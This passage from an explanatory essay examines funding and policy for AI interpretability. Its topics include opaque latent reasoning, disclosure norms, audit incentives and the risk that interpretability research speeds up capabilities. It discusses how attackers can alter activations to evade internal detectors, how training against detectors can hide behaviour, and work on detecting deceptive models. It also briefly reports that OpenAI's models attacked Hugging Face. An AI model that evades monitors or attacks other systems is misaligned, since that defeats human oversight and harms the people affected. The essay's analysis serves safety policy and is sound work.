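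Developers have a technical reason to go further, because text carries much less information than a model's activations can hold. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, an activation has 1,152 values of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits in total. A token is one of 262,144 options, or 18 bits, so it carries about a thousandth as much information as an activation could hold. However, models already reason well in human language by the end of their initial training. Engels and colleagues think moving them to purely latent reasoning would probably take a great deal of further training, and they leave open whether the leading companies will do it.

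### Norms and disclosure

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report about Astra was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". The industry's written position is softer than a red line. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), which the companies' joint safety body published in January, recommends four norms:

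- Companies should develop tests of how well people can follow a model's reasoning, and publish the results.
- All else equal, they should avoid training the chain of thought to look nice.
- All else equal, they should prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, until tools for reading a model's internals provide similar insight.
- They should treat readable reasoning as a key safety feature when they choose algorithms, data and architectures.

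The third norm is the one relevant to Astra, but the phrase "all else equal" weakens it. Companies consider latent reasoning because they expect a cheaper or more capable model, so all else is never equal when they make the choice. The Frontier Model Forum says that the loss of readable reasoning should count as a significant disadvantage, and that a company might give up a slight gain in capability to avoid a large loss of legibility, but it does not say how a company should decide when the gain is large.

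Korbak and colleagues had asked for something easier to check. They suggest that a company releasing a model whose new architecture hides its reasoning explain the decision in the document it publishes about the model's safety.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), which appeared a week after Astra's release, is more detailed. It proposes that companies regularly report the opaque serial depth of all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. They would include prototypes used only internally, since a company can abandon an architecture more easily before it has built products on it. Companies would also disclose whether their models use internal numbers instead of text to communicate with each other or to store shared memories.

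An outside organisation would verify the reports, possibly without seeing the designs. Redwood Research thinks it could be enough to interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. Reporting depth also reveals much less than describing the architecture would.

Each company would publish a policy as well, stating which architectures it thinks could allow much more latent reasoning, what evidence would convince it that one was acceptable, and how it would weigh performance against readable reasoning. Redwood Research also wants companies to reveal roughly how much they invest in such architectures, for example as a share of their research computing. Outsiders could then see a change of direction before it produced a finished model.

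Pachocki's statement about Astra is close to the kind of report Redwood Research has in mind. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so "within a factor of two of GPT-4" compares one unknown depth with another. If OpenAI gave Astra's depth as a multiple of Gemma 3 27B's, measuring both the same way, anyone could estimate how much reasoning Astra's architecture allows between one written token and the next.

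## What funding changes, and what it can speed up by accident

Reporting Astra's depth would not change OpenAI's reasons for choosing that architecture. A funder who wants companies to build something else has to provide better alternatives or change what companies gain from their choice of architecture.

### How much money goes into transparency

The largest recent sums went to Goodfire, a San Francisco company that makes tools for inspecting and editing neural networks. It raised $50 million in 2025 (Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*) and another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion (Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*). Guide Labs, the developer of Steerling-8B, raised $9.3 million in its first large round.

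Philanthropists mostly report what they spend on AI safety as a whole. The *AI safety funder bulletin* says that Longview, which advises donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave around $34 million that year, most of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Adding up such figures would count some money twice; for example, the fund is one of several contributors to the $30 million or more that one research organisation reports in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

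Grants for interpretability alone are smaller. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, is offering between $300,000 and $1 million per project in a pilot programme on detecting and correcting deceptive behaviour in language models, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026). It may invest much more if it sees signs of meaningful progress, according to *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences*. A broader Schmidt Sciences programme on trustworthy AI offers up to $5 million per project. Among public funders, Britain has a £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, and in 2024 the US National Science Foundation gave $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that lets academics experiment on the internals of large models.

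By comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta put roughly $400 billion into capital investment in 2025, much of it for AI data centres. The three company rounds add up to about $209 million, or 5 cents for every $100 of that. This overstates annual spending on interpretability, because the companies will spend the money over several years and part of Goodfire's work is scientific discovery, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in a biological model. But it leaves out the interpretability teams inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose budgets are not public. If those teams cost $500 million a year, which is only a guess, the total would still be under 20 cents per $100.

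A more practical reading of Muehlhauser's word "disproportionately" is therefore that spending on transparency should grow faster than spending on AI in general. The word cannot sensibly mean that transparent methods should get more money than opaque ones, because the $209 million would have to double almost 11 times to catch up. Even a rise from $209 million to $300 million would not be enough if the four companies doubled their investment over the same period, because the share would fall from about 5 cents per $100 to less than 4.

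The share matters less for inspection tools than for transparent substitutes. A tool can be good enough even if its makers spend a thousandth of what the model's makers spend, but the developer of a general-purpose substitute has to compete with the model itself. The field of inspection tools is also small, so a new $20 million programme is a large addition, equal to nearly a tenth of the three company rounds combined.

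### DARPA's early trial

The US government has already tried something close to Muehlhauser's proposal. DARPA's Explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021 and paid 11 teams to build systems that could explain themselves, plus another to study the psychology of explanation. Its budget was around $70 million according to press reports, or about $1.5 million a year for each team. The teams tried inherently interpretable models, neural networks trained to have more readable parts, and simpler models that imitated opaque ones, so the programme covered both arms of the proposal. DARPA wanted users, such as analysts sorting images or people supervising autonomous vehicles, to understand a system well enough to know when to trust it.

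David Gunning and colleagues reviewed the results in 2021. The teams had tested their systems on more than 12,000 people, mostly online. People preferred systems that gave explanations, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and complicated explanations could slow them down. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong. The reviewers concluded that there was no universal solution.

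As research, this was a reasonable return on a modest sum, and the programme also produced a collection of open software. But it did not change which methods companies used for their most capable systems. While it was running, OpenAI released GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the industry began to concentrate on very large transformers. Most of DARPA's teams were working on image classifiers and game-playing agents, so even their successes did not transfer easily to transformers.

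The programme's longest-lasting effect may have been on the people it funded. It helped fund early work by David Bau, who found units inside image-generating networks that controlled whether trees or doors appeared in a picture. Bau now directs NDIF. It is hard to treat the programme as a trial, because nobody knows what he and the other researchers would have done without DARPA's money. To find out, a funder would have to follow the applicants it narrowly rejected as well as those it funded.

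### Why a leading method keeps its lead

Suppose research teams choose, one after another, between an opaque method and a readable one. Half the teams care mainly about performance, so the opaque method is worth 10 to them and the readable one 8. The other half care mainly about clarity, so the values are reversed for them. Each team that adopts a method adds 0.1 to that method's value for everyone, by writing software for it, training students in it and finding its faults. The economist Brian Arthur studied models of this kind in the 1980s and called the effect increasing returns.

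At first each team follows its own preference. But if the teams arrive in random order, one method eventually gets well ahead by luck. Say 60 teams have chosen the opaque method and 35 the readable one. The next team that cares about clarity would get 8 + 6 = 14 from the opaque method and only 10 + 3.5 = 13.5 from the readable one. It chooses the opaque method, and so does every team after it. Once either method leads by more than 20 adopters, all later teams choose it, and reaching that lead takes about 440 choices on average.

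In the example, the subsidy needed to change course also grows with the lead. With a lead of 25, a subsidy worth slightly more than 0.5 would persuade the next clarity-minded team to choose the readable method. With a lead of 200, the subsidy would have to be worth more than 18, nearly twice what the method was originally worth to that team. A subsidy for alternatives would have had more effect in 2013, when Muehlhauser made his suggestion, than it would now, because the rush into deep learning had begun only a year earlier, after a neural network won an image-recognition contest.

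Arthur's model assumes that each new adopter adds as much to a technology's benefit as the last. If the benefit levels off, the leading technology is no longer certain to win. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that markets often get stuck with an inferior technology, because someone can usually profit by paying people to switch to a better one. That works best when the buyer gets the benefit. If a readable method's main advantage is a lower chance of harming people who never bought it, there is much less profit in paying people to switch.

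#### The hardware lottery

In 2020 Sara Hooker, then at Google, called it a "hardware lottery" when a research idea wins because it suits the available computers and software rather than because it is the best. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers knew the essential training method by the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran it slowly. Graphics chips, developed for video games, turned out to be very good at the multiplications that training requires. In 2012 a Google team needed 1,000 machines to train a network with a billion connections. A year later, another team trained one of that size on three machines with graphics chips.

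The story shows that a trailing method can overtake the leading one when outside conditions change. But manufacturers now design AI chips for large, dense networks, which is one reason OpenAI's readable sparse models cost so much to run. A funder could pay for better software for sparse networks, but designing and producing a competitive chip would cost far more than any grant mentioned here.

Published research has also concentrated on the leading method. According to the OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger and colleagues (2020) measured the variety of topics in about 100,000 AI papers. Variety grew from the late 2000s until the mid-2010s, then levelled off and began to decline, even as researchers published far more papers. Companies worked on a narrower range of topics than universities and were more influential, judging by citations. Some of the most prestigious universities,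 which often collaborated with companies, had similarly narrow interests.

The data cannot show that companies caused the narrowing, and concentrating on the best method may be efficient. More variety also doesn't necessarily mean more transparency, since a new kind of opaque network would add only variety. Still, the OECD essay's advice would help with both. It recommends more public computing power and data, so that academics depend less on companies, along with long-term funding for methods outside deep learning and new benchmarks that reveal deep learning's weaknesses. It also warns that policymakers may lack the expertise to choose projects well.

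Increasing returns make it hard to sell a substitute for the dominant, opaque design, but they help tools for inspecting that design. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, so a tool that works on one can often be adapted to the others, and every new user makes the tool more worthwhile to improve. This is another reason to expect more from funding tools than from funding substitutes, unless companies abandon the transformer.

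### When audits reward opacity

Governments can also create demand, by fining companies whose systems misbehave. A company that expects an audit has a reason to understand its own system first. But it may also realise that an auditor will find less in a system nobody can read. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, modelled this choice. (A later version appeared in a journal as *From Black Box to Glass Box* (2025).) The company minimises

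cost = C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p)·m·η(x)·F

Here x is how explainable the system is, and C is the cost of making it more or less explainable than it would naturally be. The probability that the system behaves properly is p, and Ψ is the cost of achieving that probability, which falls as x rises. The last term is the expected fine, where m is the probability that the regulator audits, η is the probability that an audit finds misconduct if there is any, and F is the fine.

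An invented example shows how the same audits can encourage or discourage transparency. Suppose the fine is $10 million, the regulator audits half of all companies, and a readable design costs no more to build than an opaque one. Proper behaviour costs the company $4 million × p² with the opaque design and $2 million × p² with the readable one, because engineers can find problems more easily in a readable design. The table shows the value of p that costs the company least in each case.

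| Design | Chance that an audit finds misconduct | Chance of proper behaviour | Company's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 40% | 25% | $1.75 million |
| Readable, but no easier to audit | 40% | 50% | $1.5 million |
| Readable and easier to audit | 80% | 100% | $2 million |

The company saves $250,000 by choosing the readable design if readability helps only its own engineers. If readability also doubles the auditor's success rate, the opaque design saves the company $250,000, even though the readable one is free. The public would prefer the readable design in both cases. A company in the third row's position might pay to make its system harder to understand, which Lambin and Raizonville call obfuscation.

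Requiring companies to disclose how explainable their systems are can encourage or discourage explainability. If explainability doesn't make audits more effective, disclosure always encourages it, because a company with an explainable system probably behaves better and the regulator can audit it less. If explainability makes audits much easier, the regulator may be tempted to audit explainable systems more, since those are the cases it can prove. Companies that foresee this will keep their systems opaque. Lambin and Raizonville suggest that the regulator commit in advance not to audit explainable systems more. Where audits of ordinary systems find nothing, they would consider a minimum standard of explainability, although this would first require a way to measure it.

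They also note that companies that had to prove their innocence would have a much stronger incentive to build explainable systems, and could no longer benefit from an auditor's failure to understand them. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, a law article, offers courts a framework for deciding who bears the burden of proof in disputes over transparency. It also argues that companies can make meaningful disclosures even about technically inscrutable algorithms.

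Lambin and Raizonville do not test their theoretical model on real companies. The model starts from the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which they illustrate with the DARPA graph that Rudin criticised. The main result does not depend on that trade-off, though, because the company in the example stays opaque even when transparency does not reduce accuracy. The model gives funders a reason to ask who will be able to use a new tool. Companies will adopt a tool for their own engineers more readily than one that mainly helps regulators fine them, so the second kind probably needs a legal requirement as well as a grant.

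### What governments have tried

In its section on interpretability, the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that DARPA lead a new programme on interpretability, control and robustness, that the next national plan for AI research prioritise these subjects, and that agencies hold events where academics test AI systems for transparency and security flaws. The Action Plan itself set no budget for any of this.

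The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) memo is more specific about how to pay for such work. Besides ordinary grants, it suggests prizes, tax credits for companies that do interpretability research or use interpretable systems, and advance commitments to buy tools that do not yet exist. A funder pays for a prize or purchase commitment only if someone succeeds, so researchers need other money until then. The memo also suggests research agreements in which agencies with national security expertise look for weaknesses in AI systems and interpretability researchers try to repair them.

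The memo's other proposal is that federal agencies prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI, by counting a lack of understanding as part of the price. Suppose an opaque system costs $10 million and an interpretable one $12 million, and an undetected fault would cost the agency $15 million. If the chance of such a fault is 20% for the opaque system and 5% for the interpretable one, their expected costs are $13 million and $12.75 million, so the interpretable system is cheaper overall. In practice, these probabilities are hard to estimate. FAS concedes that nobody can yet rank systems by interpretability with any confidence, and hopes the funded research will make it possible. Until then, suppliers could win contracts with appealing explanations that don't reflect how their systems actually work.

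Funding also cannot get researchers into a model that a company keeps closed. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) complained that academics studying how models reason had to concentrate on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, because OpenAI gave them no access to the internals of its own. They proposed a standard that would let outside researchers run code inside a company's secure system and see the model's calculations without being able to copy its weights. They also asked for computing power reserved for interpretability research and a federal working group on technical standards. Bau and colleagues have a stake in the outcome, since they recommend funding NDIF by name and Tom McGrath is a co-founder of Goodfire. But their point about access holds regardless, because a $1 million grant for studying deception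 in frontier models is worth much less if its holder can study only older or smaller ones.

Some laws already require explanations. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and in 2022 the federal consumer finance regulator stated that this applies however complicated the lender's algorithm is. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that people affected by certain automated decisions can demand a clear explanation of how the system used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough. Such rules create a market for additive models and rule lists, but they do little to change general-purpose models, because a lender can comply by keeping those models out of the final decision.

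#### Inspectors inside OpenAI

The most concrete step so far came in November 2026, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can see some of the same material as OpenAI's own researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Goodfire's researchers will examine models' internals during training to help find and correct faults.

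Political pressure and a series of accidents seem to have done more than research grants to bring about the assessments. OpenAI linked the assessments to its promises under the White House Accord, and they came after its models attacked Hugging Face. The grants may still have helped indirectly, because years of funding had produced organisations able to carry out the assessments.

The arrangement falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, which was to match an offer of access equal to an employee's, as Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to ask for confidential evidence to be left out of a report, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In Lambin and Raizonville's model, a company willingly adopts this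 kind of transparency because it lowers the cost of good behaviour without doing much to help a regulator.

OpenAI had earlier considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Goodfire's managers thought it would be worth more as an independent supplier to several AI companies, according to a Chinese account of that report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. If the report is accurate, one customer considered spending more on interpretability than all the grants described above combined. In that case, a philanthropist would do better to fund work with no obvious buyer, such as finding out how often the tools fail.

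### When transparency research makes AI more capable

A company might also pay $5 billion for interpretability because the tools help it build better models. People who understand why a network works often get ideas for improving it. If those ideas advance capabilities more than safety, funding the research could backfire. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan discussed this danger in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* in April 2023.

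Their worry had a recent example in a 2022 study of induction heads by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic. Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If "Mrs Ito" appears early in a text and "Mrs" appears again later, an induction head uses the word that followed the first "Mrs" to make "Ito" more likely. Olsson and colleagues argued that such heads may account for much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

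Later that year, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used this finding to improve state space models, a kind of recurrent network that can process long texts with less computation than a transformer. They built a small test of the task that induction heads perform. Transformers passed it easily, but existing state space models mostly failed. The researchers then designed H3, a state space model with parts for remembering earlier tokens and comparing them with later ones. H3 passed the test and came close to transformers at predicting ordinary text. In 2023 Michael Poli and colleagues used similar tests to develop Hyena, which matched transformers of the same size with 20% less training computation on texts of about 2,000 tokens. Mamba's designers also tested it on the induction head task, and companies including Nvidia have since built models that combine Mamba layers with attention.

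H3 and Mamba are recurrent networks, so studying one fairly opaque design helped people build others that may be harder to interpret.

#### More recent cases

A newer example has already reached widely used models. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues found that many attention heads in language models concentrate on the first few tokens of a text, even when those tokens mean nothing. The heads apparently put surplus attention there. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss, in which each head has an extra learned number that lets it attend to nothing instead. Xiao and colleagues wanted models to handle longer texts and were not doing safety research. Their work is evidence that looking inside networks can help improve them, but not that safety grants led to this improvement.

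Goodfire is closer to the case Hobbhahn and Chan had in mind. It reports using interpretability during training to halve the rate at which a language model made things up. This makes a model safer in some uses and more valuable in nearly all of them. More broadly, the company wants to give developers much finer control over what a model learns. At present, they mostly supply data and watch the loss. Goodfire presents this control as a way to make models both powerful and safe, and if it succeeds, its customers will presumably get models that are more powerful as well as safer.

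Training a model on what a tool detects also risks hiding the sign of a behaviour without removing the behaviour. In 2024 Luke Bailey and colleagues showed that attackers could alter a model's activations to evade several kinds of internal detector while the model still did what they wanted. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping some detectors out of training and using them only for the final check.

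Interpretability may also speed up AI by removing a reason for caution. FAS argues that better understanding would let the government and industry adopt AI sooner for important work, and quotes a national commission's warning that people will refuse to use systems they consider unreliable. Bau and colleagues go further, writing that "dominance in AI will come from achieving interpretability". These arguments may help win support in Washington, but a funder who believes them should also expect the research to hasten the spread of powerful systems, and risk compensation may follow.

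#### How much this matters

One reply is that the effect has been small. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, Hyena's 20% saving equals about two and a half months of ordinary progress. Even that overstates the effect, because the largest developers did not switch to Hyena, and its designers might have found the weakness in earlier models without Olsson and colleagues' work, since researchers had been testing networks on similar memory tasks for years. However, a few small examples from a young field are weak evidence of what a complete understanding of networks, which the more ambitious researchers want, would allow.

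Hobbhahn and Chan recommended deciding case by case. They would publish a finding widely if it has little potential to improve capabilities, and share it first with a small circle of trusted people if it has a lot. Publishing brings newcomers into the field and lets critics find mistakes, so keeping everything secret would also do harm. But this approach requires someone to predict how other people will use a result. In early 2022 a reviewer would have needed unusual foresight to see that a paper about repeated text would contribute to a new architecture. Secrecy also works badly when an AI company makes the discovery, because the company can use it in its next model without telling anyone else.

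Funders have more control over which projects they support. A general theory of what makes training efficient is useful mostly to people who want models to learn faster, while a deception detector is of limited use to them. Schmidt Sciences' pilot, for example, has a narrow target. It funds tools that detect deceptive behaviour, steer models away from it, and outperform simpler baselines in realistic cases. Steering is the part most likely to improve capabilities too. A funder could also pay for independent tests of existing tools, which would show developers where those tools are unreliable without helping them much to build stronger models.

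### Measuring the net effect

Most of this argument rests on anecdotes, because nobody has measured both how much a tool helps developers find flaws and how much the same tool speeds up AI development. An AI company could measure both by giving an inspection tool to half of its training teams, chosen at random, and planting the same kinds of flaw in every team's model. After six months, it would compare how many flaws each group had found and how much computation each had needed to reach a given level of performance.

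Suppose the teams with the tool found 10 more flaws in every 100 and saved 3% of their computation. If algorithms keep improving at Epoch AI's estimated rate, that saving would bring later models forward by about 11 days. Most people who worry about AI risk would probably accept this in return for finding another tenth of the flaws. If the tool instead saved 30% and found only one more flaw in every 100, later models would arrive about four months sooner, and the trade-off would look much worse.

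Such an experiment would miss benefits that take years to appear, including new architectures. To measure those, researchers could list the important design changes in openly available models, ask the engineers where each idea came from, and count how many depended on interpretability research. Engineers' memories are imperfect, but their answers would be better evidence than citations, which authors often add after the work is done.

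To learn whether extra grants change anything, funders would also need to compare similar projects that did and did not receive money. They could choose by lottery among applications that reviewers rated equally. Several years later, they could check which tools existed, which companies used them, and whether anyone had delayed or changed a model because of the tools' results.
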